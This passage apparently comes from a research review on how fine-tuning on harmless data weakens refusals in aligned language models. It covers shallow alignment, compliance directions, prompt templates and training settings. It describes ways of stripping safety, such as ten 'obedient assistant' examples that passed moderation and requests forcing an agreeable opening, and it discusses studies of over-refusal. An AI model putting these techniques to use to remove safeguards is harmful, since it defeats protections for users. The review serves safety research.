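Very short answers are an extreme case because they consist of little but an opening. Guan and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on sets of 100 examples grouped by answer length and tested each version on one HEx-PHI category. Training on answers of fewer than four tokens removed many refusals and produced an exceptionally high harmfulness score. It also made the model much less useful. When asked to recommend an addictive medicine, one version answered with only the name of an illegal drug. The researchers attribute the loss of refusals to shallow alignment, but they consider the practical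 harm limited because the answers contain so little detail.

A new opening does not always do so much damage. In the experiments by Alssum and colleagues, training on film-review labelling did far less damage than training on GSM8K. Wang, Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B to sort news articles by topic, with no harmful examples, and its StrongREJECT rate went from 1.6% to 1.3%. Both groups used LoRA, which may have limited the damage, but Alssum and colleagues also used it for GSM8K, so it can't explain the difference between their two datasets. The training requests in such tasks are all alike, so the model may learn to give a bare label only for requests of that kind.

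### Prompt templates

If fine-tuning teaches a model to use a new opening in a particular context, changing that context should bring back some refusals. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found this by varying the prompt template, the fixed text that surrounds each user's request. The researchers trained the Llama 2 chat model on GSM8K for six epochs, with or without Meta's recommended safety prompt, an instruction to be helpful but safe. They then tested each version with and without that prompt. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of 400 DirectHarm4 requests for which GPT-4 gave the answer a score of 5.

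| Safety prompt in training | Safety prompt in use | Maths problems solved | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | No | 20.3% | 2.8% |
| Not fine-tuned | Yes | 6.5% | 0% |
| No | No | 33.4% | 11.0% |
| Yes | Yes | 33.5% | 18.1% |
| No | Yes | 30.0% | 1.1% |
| Yes | No | 31.6% | 6.8% |

The model trained without the safety prompt but given it in use kept nearly all its refusals and lost about 3.5 points of accuracy. More surprisingly, the model trained with the safety prompt was safer when the prompt was left out in use (last row), presumably because it had learned to expect a mathematics problem after the prompt.

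The same strategy worked for GPT-3.5 Turbo. When used with the safety prompt, the model had an ASR of 4.5% if it had been fine-tuned without the prompt and 27.0% if it had been fine-tuned with it. But fine-tuning with the prompt and then leaving it out during use did not help GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its ASR was then 36.3%, compared with 27.3% before fine-tuning. Lyu and colleagues say they do not yet understand the mechanism.

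They also wrote 100 requests that start like a GSM8K problem and end by asking for a social media post that encourages dangerous behaviour. Training on GSM8K without a safety prompt raised the ASR on these from 4% to 22%. Adding 2,483 harmful requests with safe answers to the training data brought the ASR on AdvBench and DirectHarm4 almost to zero, but left it at 14% on the disguised requests. Using the safety prompt only after training, without the added examples, reduced the ASR on the disguised requests to 5%. Rehearsal may therefore seem to protect a model more fully than it does if the test requests resemble the rehearsed ones.

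Style can act as a context too. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 harmless requests reworded to ask for a list or a poem. The attack success rate rose sharply for harmful requests in the same style, and mixing in requests without the style reduced the rise. If training on lists made "1." more probable everywhere, the style of the harmful request should matter much less. Training on lists did cause broad damage in experiments by He and colleagues, but their learning rate was ten times higher, and many AdvBench requests ask for instructions or a guide, which a model would write as a list.

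A company that tests its fine-tuned model with plain harmful requests, or without the template its customers will use, can therefore miss much of the loss of safety. In the table above, such a test would have found a rate of 6.8% for a model whose rate in use was 18.1%.

### Safety training that reaches further into the answer

If shallow training is the problem, deeper training should help. Qi and colleagues trained the Llama 2 chat model to refuse 256 harmful requests, even partway through a harmful answer. In half of the training samples, the refusal came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, and in the other half it came at the start. To preserve the model's other abilities, they mixed in Alpaca requests with the model's own answers. When they started the retrained model's response with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it completed the answer 2.8% of the time,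 compared with 42.1% for the original model.

The deeper training also protected the model during ordinary fine-tuning without warm-up.

| Training data | Original model, ASR after training | Deepened model, ASR after training |
|---|---|---|
| SamSum | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| SQL Create Context | 15.4% | 3.8% |
| GSM8K | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |

Some of this protection could come from the extra refusals rather than from where they occur. The right comparison would be a model trained on the same 256 requests with ordinary refusals. Guo and colleagues offer a rough substitute, though they used a different model and a learning rate two and a half times higher. The roughly 10,000 ordinary refusals described earlier did not protect their Llama 3.1 8B from 100 Alpaca examples. A version they aligned with DPO fared no better, and its ASR rose from 0% to 67.0%. So more safety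 training of the usual kind is not enough, which makes depth a plausible explanation for the better result.

More recent work confirms that training can affect later parts of the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged form of preference training that suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO. The resulting models also resisted forced openings better, but they might still lose their refusals during fine-tuning, which, unlike a forced opening, changes the weights. The term *shallow* describes only a model's control over its answer. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), a model's internal signs that a text is harmful become clearer further into the answer, even though the model keeps writing.

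### Openings and content

New answer openings cannot fully explain the loss of safety. *No, of Course I Can!* (2025) reports that having the original model write the first 15 tokens of each answer blocks earlier attacks that used harmless data, but that other fine-tuning can remove safety even when the opening is protected.

The rankings by content are harder for this view to explain. The Alpaca examples that He and colleagues selected by representation matching were all lists, but they led to nearly twice the ASR of random lists, so something besides the list format must account for the difference. Reddy and colleagues filtered data better with gradients from whole answers, which also suggests that later tokens matter.

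A defender could reply that the riskiest examples may still have the least familiar openings, whatever else they share. Yang and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since Alpaca and Dolly did much less damage once the model had rewritten the answers in its own words. But rewriting changed the whole answer, so a better test would replace only the first five or ten tokens with the aligned model's usual opening. If the top-ranked examples then did no more damage than random ones, the rankings would have reflected differences in openings.

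## The view that helpful answers teach general compliance

Lists, arithmetic solutions and short factual answers begin differently, but they all do what the request asks, as does nearly every response in Alpaca. On the compliance view, training on these examples teaches a model to write lists and solve word problems, and also makes it more likely to comply with requests in general, including ones it used to refuse.

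The argument has three premises:

1. Helpfulness training rewards a model for doing what a request asks.
2. Refusing is an exception to that rule, which safety training adds for harmful requests.
3. Further examples of doing what is asked strengthen the rule for requests in general, not only for requests like those in the examples.

On the forgetting view, lack of practice is enough to weaken refusals. On the compliance view, harmless examples also train the model not to refuse, so examples it was more inclined to refuse before fine-tuning should do more damage.

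A simple sketch makes this precise. Suppose a model complies with a request $x$ with probability

$$p(\text{comply} \mid x) = \sigma\big(c - h(x)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, $h(x)$ is how harmful the request looks to the model, and $c$ is its general readiness to comply. Training on an answer that complies lowers $-\log p(\text{comply} \mid x)$, and each gradient step raises $c$ in proportion to $1 - p(\text{comply} \mid x)$, the probability of a refusal. An example that the model would have answered anyway hardly changes $c$. An example that it would almost certainly have refused changes $c$ a lot, even if the request is harmless. But training can also lower $h(x)$ for one recognisable kind of request, which leaves the model's behaviour on other requests as it was. Real models have no single number $c$, but the sketch identifies two things to measure: how often the model refuses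 the training requests beforehand, and how general the resulting change is.

### The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness

Early research on RLHF gives good support to the first two premises. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers compare pairs of answers from a chat model. Some workers made ordinary requests and chose the more helpful answer. Others tried to elicit harmful answers and chose the more harmful of the two. The researchers then trained preference models, which predict which answer people would prefer, on different mixtures of the two kinds of comparison.

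A preference model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa. A model that had learned nothing relevant would have scored at chance, so these models were systematically choosing the wrong answer. *Safe RLHF* (2023) illustrates why with a question about how to become a serial killer, where the more complete answer is more helpful but the refusal is less harmful.

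Chat models showed the same conflict. Bai and colleagues found that a model trained only to be helpful was far easier to provoke into harmful answers than one also trained to be harmless. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), the same group first trained assistants only to be helpful, then added refusal by training them to be harmless.

Helpfulness and harmlessness do not always conflict, however. Preference models trained on a mixture of data for both goals learned both. Giving harmlessness ten times as much weight in the loss reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. Bai and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones. They also added comparisons of summaries to the mixture, which did not worsen performance on either goal. A model can therefore learn a skill and remain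 harmless, at least while harmlessness examples stay in the training data.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) calls this conflict *competing objectives* and uses it to explain some jailbreaks. If a harmful request includes an instruction to begin with an agreeable phrase, the model tends to follow that instruction, because training has penalised it for refusing harmless instructions. Such attacks exploit the existing balance without changing the model's weights, whereas the third premise is that harmless training shifts the balance.

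### Instruction following from poems and recipes

The best evidence that training on narrow data can have broad effects comes from models that had no safety training. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained two pretrained models on one kind of task at a time, using 374 to 1,000 examples of each. They then gave the models varied, ordinary requests. A language model compared the answers with those of the same pretrained model after normal instruction tuning, so a win rate of 50% would mean equal quality.

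| Training data | Llama 2 7B, win rate | OLMo 7B, win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| GSM8K | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model trained only on poems still gave biographies and recipes when asked for them. The model trained on GSM8K answered general questions in ordinary prose, but often ended with the hash signs and number that close a GSM8K solution. The chess-trained models were the exception, answering almost everything with a list of moves. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is partly because nearly all chess games begin in one of a few ways.

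A pretrained model also seems to need only a small change to follow instructions instead of continuing a text. Hewitt and colleagues got a win rate of 24.4% from the pretrained Llama 2, with no further training, by applying three hand-written rules to its word probabilities. One rule made the model more likely to stop as the answer grew longer, and another penalised repetition. The third changed the probabilities of 15 words. It made "I", "We" and "Should" less likely because the pretrained model tended to use them to decline requests it should have answered. This resembles the effect described in the previous section, where new openings displace the "I" of "I cannot" in aligned models.

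These results support part of the third premise, that examples of one task can make a model follow instructions in general. But an aligned model already does this, so harmless data cannot teach it to. Hewitt and colleagues also did not test harmful requests. They are still right to advise developers who have tuned a model for one task to test its safety as if they were releasing a general chatbot.

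### Ten examples of obedience

In their 2023 study, Qi and colleagues tried to teach obedience directly by writing ten examples that present the model as a wholly obedient assistant. In some, the model restates this identity, and in others it gives a fixed agreeable opening and then carries out a harmless request. Neither OpenAI's moderation system nor the GPT-4 judge flagged any of the examples. The table shows the share of HEx-PHI requests for which the model's answer received the judge's top harmfulness score.

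| Model | Before | 3 epochs | 5 epochs | 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 7.3% | 49.1% | 87.3% |
| Llama 2 chat, 7B | 0% | 54.2% | 72.1% | 68.2% |

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, this is about as much damage as ten openly harmful examples did. The result shows that a model can lose nearly all its refusals without seeing a harmful request or answer in training. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary fine-tuning, because Qi and colleagues built the examples for this purpose and tested the models with a system prompt and request format that matched the training data. The original models refused under the same system prompt, so the prompt was not sufficient alone, but it may have been necessary.

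Later results suggest that the matching prompt mattered. In their study of Safety Offset Learning, published in October 2026, Wang, Hu and colleagues trained three newer models on identity examples of this kind and tested them in a standard setup, apparently without the prompt. The mean harmfulness scores on AdvBench were 1.26 for Llama 3.2 3B, 1.00 for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.07 for Qwen3 4B, all at or near the minimum of 1. The low scores could also be due to the newer models or the use of LoRA. But a model that had become obedient in general should have obeyed without being reminded of its new identity.

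The damage was also fairly easy to reduce. When Qi and colleagues added ten safety examples to the ten identity examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after training was 13.0% instead of 87.3%.

### Harmless requests that a model refuses

Aligned models refuse some harmless requests, usually because they are worded like harmful ones. Training a model on helpful answers to these requests teaches it to comply where it would have refused, as harmful fine-tuning also does. Wang, Hu and colleagues call it *safety offset learning* when this change carries over to harmful requests.

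Their most informative experiment compares two sets of harmless requests that Llama 3.1 8B refused about equally often, 91% of the time for one set and 94% for the other. Both sets came with the same ordinary answers. Only in the second set did a predictable surface cue accompany whatever had made the model refuse, so the model could learn to disregard the cue without changing its other refusals. After 300 training steps, the attack success rate on AdvBench was 69% for the model trained without the cue and 5% for the model trained with it.

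The full experiment had nine sets, with one training run for each.

| Harmless training requests | Refused before training | ASR after training |
|---|---|---|
| Six sets with a predictable cue | 64% to 100% | 5% to 17% |
| No predictable cue, weak | 33% | 11% |
| No predictable cue, medium | 43% | 32% |
| No predictable cue, strong | 91% | 69% |

Each set was run only once, so small differences mean little, but a gap of 64 points is far larger than the spread other researchers have found between runs. The pattern matches the sketch. When the model could lower $h(x)$ for one recognisable kind of request, it did so and kept refusing other kinds. Otherwise, the change was general, and it was larger when the model had initially refused more of the training requests. Wang, Hu and colleagues conclude that a general change requires both that the model refuses many of the training requests at first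 and that no narrow rule is available.

A second experiment varied only how often the model initially refused the requests. The experiment used 100 Alpaca examples with their answers unchanged and four versions of the requests, which Llama 3.1 8B refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the time. After training, the mean harmfulness scores on AdvBench were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, respectively. Training on the original requests gave a score of 1.00.

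The attack success rates overstate the damage, because Wang and colleagues count any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. Their main dataset had 1,000 harmless examples, about a third of which Llama 3.1 8B initially refused. After training on it, the model had an attack success rate of 94% but a mean harmfulness score of 2.82, compared with 4.64 after training on openly harmful data. It still refused ordinary requests about as often as before, turning down 3.5% of 200 Alpaca requests that were not in its training data, compared with 3.0% before training.

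Rewording the requests was not enough to cause this. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on a set whose requests were reworded for no particular purpose gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 16%, compared with 4% for unchanged Alpaca examples and 94% for the main dataset.

An important control for this view failed. If the damage comes from answering requests that the model would have refused, then training on the same requests paired with refusals should do no damage. The attack success rate did drop to 0%, but only because the models had learned to refuse almost anything. One refused all 200 ordinary Alpaca requests, and another, trained on more varied refusals, refused 66.5% of them. Wang and colleagues rightly treat the question as unresolved. A better control would use refusals as varied as the answers they replace, or mix in ordinary requests with helpful answers.

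### A compliance direction inside the model

Zhang and colleagues looked for the same change in a model's internal activations. In *DataShield* (June 2026), they define one direction for recognising harm and another for complying. For the first, they take the activations at the last token of a request and subtract the average for 100 harmful requests from the average for 100 harmless ones. For the second, they average the activations over the tokens of an answer and compare harmful answers with refusals of the same requests:

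$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(h(x_i, y_i^{\text{harmful}}) - h(x_i, y_i^{\text{refusal}})\Big).$$

In the middle layers of Llama 3 8B, the two directions were almost at right angles. The compliance direction also separated answers from refusals when the requests were harmless, which is some evidence that it represents compliance and not just harmful content.

They then fine-tuned the model on benign data and measured how its activations on DirectHarm4 requests had moved. The activations moved much further towards compliance than along the harm direction, where they shifted very slightly towards harmless. Harmful and harmless requests also remained clearly separable. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned model still recognises harmful requests but is more willing to comply with them. In terms of the sketch, $c$ rose and $h(x)$ hardly changed.

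That reading is plausible, but the comparison of sizes is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two directions have different scales. A small movement along one could affect behaviour more than a large movement along the other.

The same direction gives a score for each training example. If $y'$ is the training answer, $y$ is the answer that the original model would have given, and $\hat v$ is the compliance direction scaled to length 1, the score is

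$$\text{score}(x) = \big(h(y') - h(y)\big)\cdot \hat v.$$

Generating the model's own answer to every request would be slow, so they instead use the activations at the last token of the request. They calculate the score at the single layer where answers and refusals differ most clearly. The table shows the share of DirectHarm4 requests that drew a harmful answer, according to Llama Guard 3, after training on 1,000 examples.

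| Model | Dataset | Before training | Bottom 1,000 | Random 1,000 | Top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Alpaca | 12.8% | 1.5% | 36.8% | 63.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | Dolly | 12.8% | 2.0% | 37.0% | 91.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Alpaca | 11.0% | 0.8% | 26.3% | 47.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dolly | 11.0% | 3.3% | 21.5% | 84.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Alpaca | 9.5% | 0% | 26.3% | 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Dolly | 9.5% | 10.2% | 26.8% | 83.5% |

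This is a much cleaner separation than two-sided gradient matching achieved on the same models and datasets. In five of the six cases, fine-tuning on the bottom-ranked examples made the model safer than before. The published Alpaca dataset contains some refusals, and if the bottom sets included any of them, that would explain part of the improvement on Alpaca.

The score also did better than gradient matching in the filtering test described earlier.

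| Model | Dataset | All 10,000 examples | Top 20% removed | Share of the rise prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Alpaca | 23.8% | 14.3% | 86% |
| Llama 3 8B | Dolly | 79.0% | 60.0% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Alpaca | 61.8% | 32.5% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dolly | 80.5% | 47.0% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Alpaca | 61.8% | 26.8% | 67% |

(The table leaves out Qwen2.5 on Dolly because its figures probably contain a copying error.) A fifth of the examples thus seems to account for roughly half of the damage, though the other four fifths still do considerable harm on Dolly.

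Success at ranking examples does not establish that compliance is the cause. The direction runs from refusals to harmful answers, so an example scores highly if its answer resembles harmful answers more than refusals. LARF uses nearly the same contrast, and its results were the closest in most of these tests. The results therefore support the compliance view about as well as they support the view that some harmless examples resemble harmful ones. A direction that contrasts helpful answers to harmless requests with refusals of such requests would better distinguish the two views.

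### Open-ended questions and long answers

Examples in Dolly are labeled by type, so Zhang and colleagues could check which types their score ranked as riskiest. For all three models, brainstorming and open-ended questions were much more common among the 1,000 riskiest examples than among the 1,000 safest. The safest were mostly classification, extracting information from a passage, and answering questions about a supplied text. The riskiest examples also had considerably longer answers.

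The compliance view can easily explain why training a model to pick an answer would do less damage than training it to give open-ended advice. A model only has to pick one of two answers to say whether cats have wings, but it has to write several paragraphs of its own to answer a question about parenting, as it would in complying with a harmful request. Alssum and colleagues found that film-review labels did little damage, which fits this pattern. They also found that GSM8K, a set of math word problems, did a great deal of damage, which does not fit, because a word problem has one correct answer.

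The compliance direction may partly measure length, because refusals are usually short and harmful answers long. The score would then favour long answers regardless of their content. Guan and colleagues found serious damage from answers of only a few words, so the damage does not require long answers. Comparing open and closed questions with answers of equal length would help separate the effect of question type from that of length.

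Some of the top-ranked examples are also not entirely benign. One of the three that Zhang and colleagues print is a request for a way to fake an illness to get out of school, and the answer gives a method. Another is a request for quick ways to lose all of one's money. When they ranked Dolly by Llama Guard's estimate of how unsafe each example was, training Llama 3 on the top 1,000 gave an ASR of 82.5%, not far below the 91.0% for their own score. A cautious model might well refuse such requests, so the compliance score may work partly by finding them.

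### How much refusal is there to unlearn?

The main objection to the compliance view is that aligned models seldom refuse anything in Alpaca or Dolly, so training on either dataset gives them very few examples of complying with requests they would have refused.

Wang, Hu and colleagues' own audit supports this. They counted refusals by searching for refusal phrases, and found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 3.0% of the 200 ordinary Alpaca requests. It refused 2.0% of the 100 Alpaca requests that He and colleagues' method ranks as most dangerous, and 1.0% of them after training, so training removed about one refusal. Yet those 100 examples did more damage than ordinary Alpaca data, with mean harmfulness scores of 1.59 against 1.13 on AdvBench and 2.24 against 1.69 on HarmBench. A higher refusal rate therefore can't explain why the selected examples are more dangerous.

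The audit also provides evidence against a possible defense of this view, that the model was inclined to refuse requests even though it answered them. Wang and colleagues measured the probability of a standard one-sentence refusal for 658 of their altered requests and for the Alpaca requests from which they derived them. For the original requests, the average log-probability was −24.5, or about 1 in 40 billion. Other wordings of a refusal would add to this probability, and these requests may have been among the least suspicious, since the model also answered all the altered versions. Even so, the model seems to have had almost no inclination to refuse the original requests.

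A better reply is that a few refused examples may be enough, since 3% of Alpaca would be about 1,500 requests and ten openly harmful examples can undo most of a model's safety training. But Wang and colleagues' results on mixtures make this doubtful. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on sets of 1,000 examples, varying the share from their own dataset and filling the rest with ordinary Alpaca examples.

| Share from the Safety Offset dataset | ASR on AdvBench | Mean harmfulness score |
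|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 1.04 |
| 10% | 11% | 1.33 |
| 50% | 15% | 1.40 |
| 70% | 30% | 1.48 |
| 90% | 72% | 2.27 |
| 100% | 94% | 2.47 |

Small shares had little effect, but the choice of filler may matter. With 1,000 examples from the same dataset, the ASR was still 96% when the researchers added 2,000 dialogue summaries, and 56% when they added 2,000 GSM8K problems. General instructions may counteract the effect better than a narrow task does, or the number of such examples may matter more than their share. Either way, ordinary Alpaca data come close to the top row of the table.

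The reply fails completely for small datasets. Fine-tuning on Guo and colleagues' 100 Alpaca examples raised the ASR of Llama 3.1 8B from 6.2% to 75.4%, yet at the audit's refusal rate, only about three of those requests would have been refused. Wang and colleagues trained the same model on 1,000 ordinary Alpaca examples, with different training settings, and saw almost no damage. Unlearning refusals of the training requests cannot explain why the smaller dataset did so much more damage.

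A looser version of the compliance view may still hold. An aligned model may answer an ordinary question but add warnings, qualifications or advice to consult a professional, whereas the answers in Alpaca and Dolly contain only what was asked for. Training on them could teach a model to comply more bluntly, even where it never refused. Zhang and colleagues' score is compatible with this view because it compares the training answer with what the model would have done, whether or not that was a refusal. But their evidence that the score tracks degrees of compliance is weak. They found a correlation above 0.9 with GPT-4's ratings of compliance, but they measured it across whole sets of answers, many of which were refusals.

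A simple experiment would show how much the narrower version explains. A researcher could remove the few percent of Alpaca requests that the model refuses, train on the rest, and compare the result with that of training after removing the same number of requests at random.

### What over-refusal adds

If fine-tuning makes a model more compliant in general, it should also reduce *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests that look harmful. In the sketch, a rise in $c$ affects both harmful and harmless requests, and the model should stop refusing the harmless ones sooner because they look less harmful.

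Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's figures, described earlier, fit this view well. Plain fine-tuning removed 85% of Llama 3 8B's refusals of suspicious-looking harmless requests, but only about a third of its safe answers to harmful ones. For Mistral 7B, the losses were 70% and 37%.

The sketch also predicts that the log-odds of compliance, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, should rise by the same amount for both kinds of request. They rose by 3.0 for harmless requests and 2.3 for harmful ones in Llama, and by 1.3 and 0.7 in Mistral. A general shift towards compliance therefore accounts for much of the change, though not all of it. (The two tests use different judges, and an unsafe answer is not quite the same thing as compliance, so exact agreement would be surprising.)

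Forgetting refusal training would produce a similar pattern, so this result is not evidence for the compliance view over the forgetting view. It does count against the idea that fine-tuning makes a model unable to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Refusals of harmless requests fell far more than refusals of harmful ones, whereas a model that could not tell them apart should have refused the two kinds in more equal numbers.

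Over-refusal also illustrates how simple a habit refusal can be. Bai and colleagues found that early versions of their assistant responded to almost any sensitive remark with the same exaggerated caution, such as advising users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. They think training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough, since a model can score well on harmful requests by declining to answer. They partly corrected this by training on a larger share of helpfulness requests. According to the compliance view, fine-tuning on harmless data unintentionally has a similar effect.

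### Shared weights, a shared direction or a shared rule

Those who hold that helpfulness and harmlessness "overlap" in a model can mean three things, and the evidence for them differs a good deal.

Helpfulness and refusal may depend on the same parts of the network. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) reports on 54 small reward models ("preference models" in Bai and colleagues' terms) trained on helpfulness comparisons, harmlessness comparisons or both. The researchers compared the most active 10% of neurons in the helpfulness-only models with the most active 10% in the harmlessness-only models. Of the neurons in either set, about 50% were in both, compared with 30% for random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer.

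To see what the shared neurons do, Tanwar and Atanasova copied those neurons' activations from each single-purpose model into the mixed one. On safety tests, activations from the two single-purpose models usually pushed the mixed model in opposite directions. The average agreement was −0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.375 for random neurons. On helpfulness tests, it was close to zero for both shared and random neurons.

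They also tested over-refusal with XSTest, which contains both harmful requests and harmless ones that sound harmful. The harmlessness models preferred the right response for 98.7% of the requests that should be refused but only 5.8% of those that should be answered. Switching off the models' most active neurons lowered the first figure by 27 points and raised the second by the same amount. These changes are consistent with a single mechanism that shifts the models between refusing and complying, but also with the models choosing more randomly, since both figures moved towards 50%.

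The experiments with copied activations are better evidence that the two goals compete for the same neurons, but they used small models that score answers rather than chat models that write them. Even if the goals do share neurons, training on helpful answers could in principle strengthen refusals instead of weakening them.

Harmless and harmful fine-tuning may move a model's weights in similar directions. Wang, Hu and colleagues trained on 100 examples for 25 steps, then compared the changes in one group of attention matrices with those produced by two openly harmful datasets. The cosine similarities to the two harmful updates were 0.30 and 0.14 for their own data, Alpaca examples with altered requests, and 0.29 and 0.11 for the same examples with the original requests. The two harmless updates were about equally similar to the harmful ones, although only one of the harmless datasets does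 much damage to refusals.

They found a somewhat larger gap in the 5% of entries where their two harmless updates differed most, with cosines of 0.23 and 0.13 for their own data compared with 0.20 and 0.04 for ordinary Alpaca. These differences are small, and they are hard to interpret because the entries were selected by how much the updates differed. Similarity of the whole update is a poor predictor of lost refusals, as Springer and colleagues' results for selected Alpaca examples also suggested.

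In one version of this view, a model may learn a general rule such as "answer instead of refusing" from harmless requests and apply it to harmful ones. This version has the strongest support. Wang and colleagues varied whether a narrower rule was available while keeping the answers and the amount of initial refusal nearly the same, and the attack success rate (ASR) changed from 5% to 69%. Hewitt and colleagues found the same contrast between narrow and general learning in pretrained models, using chess games and poems.

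The evidence for this view comes almost entirely from requests that someone had altered to provoke refusals. For the unaltered Alpaca and Dolly datasets, a shared rule is a reasonable explanation for the damage done by borderline requests, such as the one about faking an illness, and for the parallel drop in over-refusal. It does not explain how 100 ordinary examples can remove most of the model's refusals in 25 steps, since the model would have answered nearly all of them anyway.

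## The view that poor training settings cause most of the loss

In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, 25 training steps on 100 ordinary examples removed most of a model's refusals. Those steps updated all the weights, at a learning rate 2.5 times what Qi and colleagues used in their main benign runs. Kim and colleagues argue that choices like these cause most of the loss. In their view, a model can be fine-tuned on harmless data without losing its refusals, and the usual cause of the loss is unstable training that moves the weights too far from their starting values.

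They fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on Dolly and on Alpaca, first with default settings (a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and batches of 8 on each of two processors) and then with the best combination of settings they found. They also tried mixing in safety examples and averaging the weights during training. The table gives the ASR on AdvBench, measured by keyword search, the mean harmfulness score assigned by GPT-4o, from 1 to 5, and the score out of 10 on MT-Bench, which tests general conversation.

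| Training | Dolly: ASR | Dolly: harmfulness | Dolly: MT-Bench | Alpaca: ASR | Alpaca: harmfulness | Alpaca: MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 15.96% | 1.59 | 4.46 | 18.46% | 1.63 | 4.98 |
| Best settings | 4.62% | 1.34 | 4.89 | 8.08% | 1.34 | 4.67 |
| Safety examples mixed in | 4.81% | 1.42 | 4.30 | 9.81% | 1.55 | 4.97 |
| Averaged weights | 2.70% | 1.02 | 4.33 | 3.08% | 1.05 | 5.38 |

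On Dolly, better settings reduced the number of requests that the model failed to refuse from 83 to 24 out of 520. The original model failed to refuse only one of the same requests when Peng and colleagues tested it. By this count, better settings prevented about 70% of the loss on Dolly and 57% on Alpaca. They prevented a smaller share of the rise in the judge's scores, slightly less than half on either dataset if the original model scored close to the minimum of 1.

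Kim and colleagues present this as a correction to the 16% that Qi and colleagues had reported. But Qi and colleagues used the officially recommended batch size of 128, which is much gentler than the default settings in the table, and still got 16.1% for Alpaca and 12.1% for Dolly. The two papers used different tests, so their percentages aren't comparable, but poor settings don't explain Qi and colleagues' result well.

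### Learning rate, batch size and gradient accumulation

Qi and colleagues had already found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made Llama 2 more harmful when they fine-tuned it on Alpaca. The settings they tested included a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ with batches of 16, 32 or 64. They suggested that large, unstable updates caused this effect.

Each training step combines a pull shared by most examples with noise from the particular examples in the batch. Over $N$ steps at learning rate $\eta$, the shared pull moves the weights a distance roughly proportional to $\eta N$. The noise partly cancels, so it grows only as about $\eta\sqrt{N/B}$, where $B$ is the batch size. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps therefore gives the same progress with 29% less noise. With the number of steps fixed, quadrupling the batch size halves the noise.

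Kim and colleagues list gradient accumulation as a separate setting and found that more of it lowered the attack success rate (ASR). This is effectively a second test of batch size, because accumulating gradients over more steps increases the number of examples used for each update.

Larger batches also mean fewer steps. One epoch on Dolly takes about 900 steps at a batch size of 16, but 56 steps at a batch size of 256. Kim and colleagues trained for more epochs to make up for slower learning, but five epochs with the larger batches come to only 281 steps. A model trained that way may be safer because its updates are less noisy or because there are fewer of them.

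The effect of extra epochs depended on the learning rate. At $5 \times 10^{-5}$, the ASR stayed high however long training went on. At $2 \times 10^{-5}$, it fell from about 16% to 8.56% with more epochs, while MT-Bench scores stayed the same or improved. Kim and colleagues think the lower rate lets the model settle in a more stable region.

The best support from another group for this view is the warm-up experiment by Qi, Panda and colleagues. Starting training more gently prevented most of the damage to safety from fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, even though the data and loss function were the same.

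### The safety basin

Kim and colleagues explain their results by the *safety basin*, a region around the aligned weights within which a model keeps refusing. Peng and colleagues introduced the term for the pattern in their random-noise experiment, where safety survived small changes to the weights and then collapsed. They measured safety along a line through the weights,

$$f(\alpha) = S(\theta + \alpha \hat d),$$

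where $S$ is the ASR and $\hat d$ is a random direction, scaled so that in each layer it is as long as the layer's own weights. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the change is a tenth of the size of the weights. Unlike safety, scores on mathematics, history and policy questions declined gradually from the start. There should therefore be a range of distances at which a model has lost its refusals but is still useful.

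Kim and colleagues likewise found that random noise with a standard deviation of 0.004 per weight removed the Llama model's refusals but lowered its MT-Bench score only slowly. Their fine-tuned models tended to have a higher ASR the farther their weights were from the original. When they merged a fine-tuned model with the original in equal parts, the ASR fell below 3%.

Distance alone, though, probably doesn't take a model out of the basin. With AdamW, each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most. Over the 25 steps in the runs by He and colleagues, a weight could therefore move by about 0.001, well below the noise level at which refusals disappeared. Yet those runs removed many refusals, and the selected Alpaca examples did over five times as much damage as random ones under identical settings. Training can evidently take a model out of the basin with a much smaller change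 to the weights than random noise requires, and the size of that change depends on the data.

By the same arithmetic, noisy batches alone are unlikely to do the damage. Over 900 steps at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, pure noise would move a typical weight by about 0.0006. Gentler settings probably help mostly by limiting how far training moves the weights in the direction the batches share.

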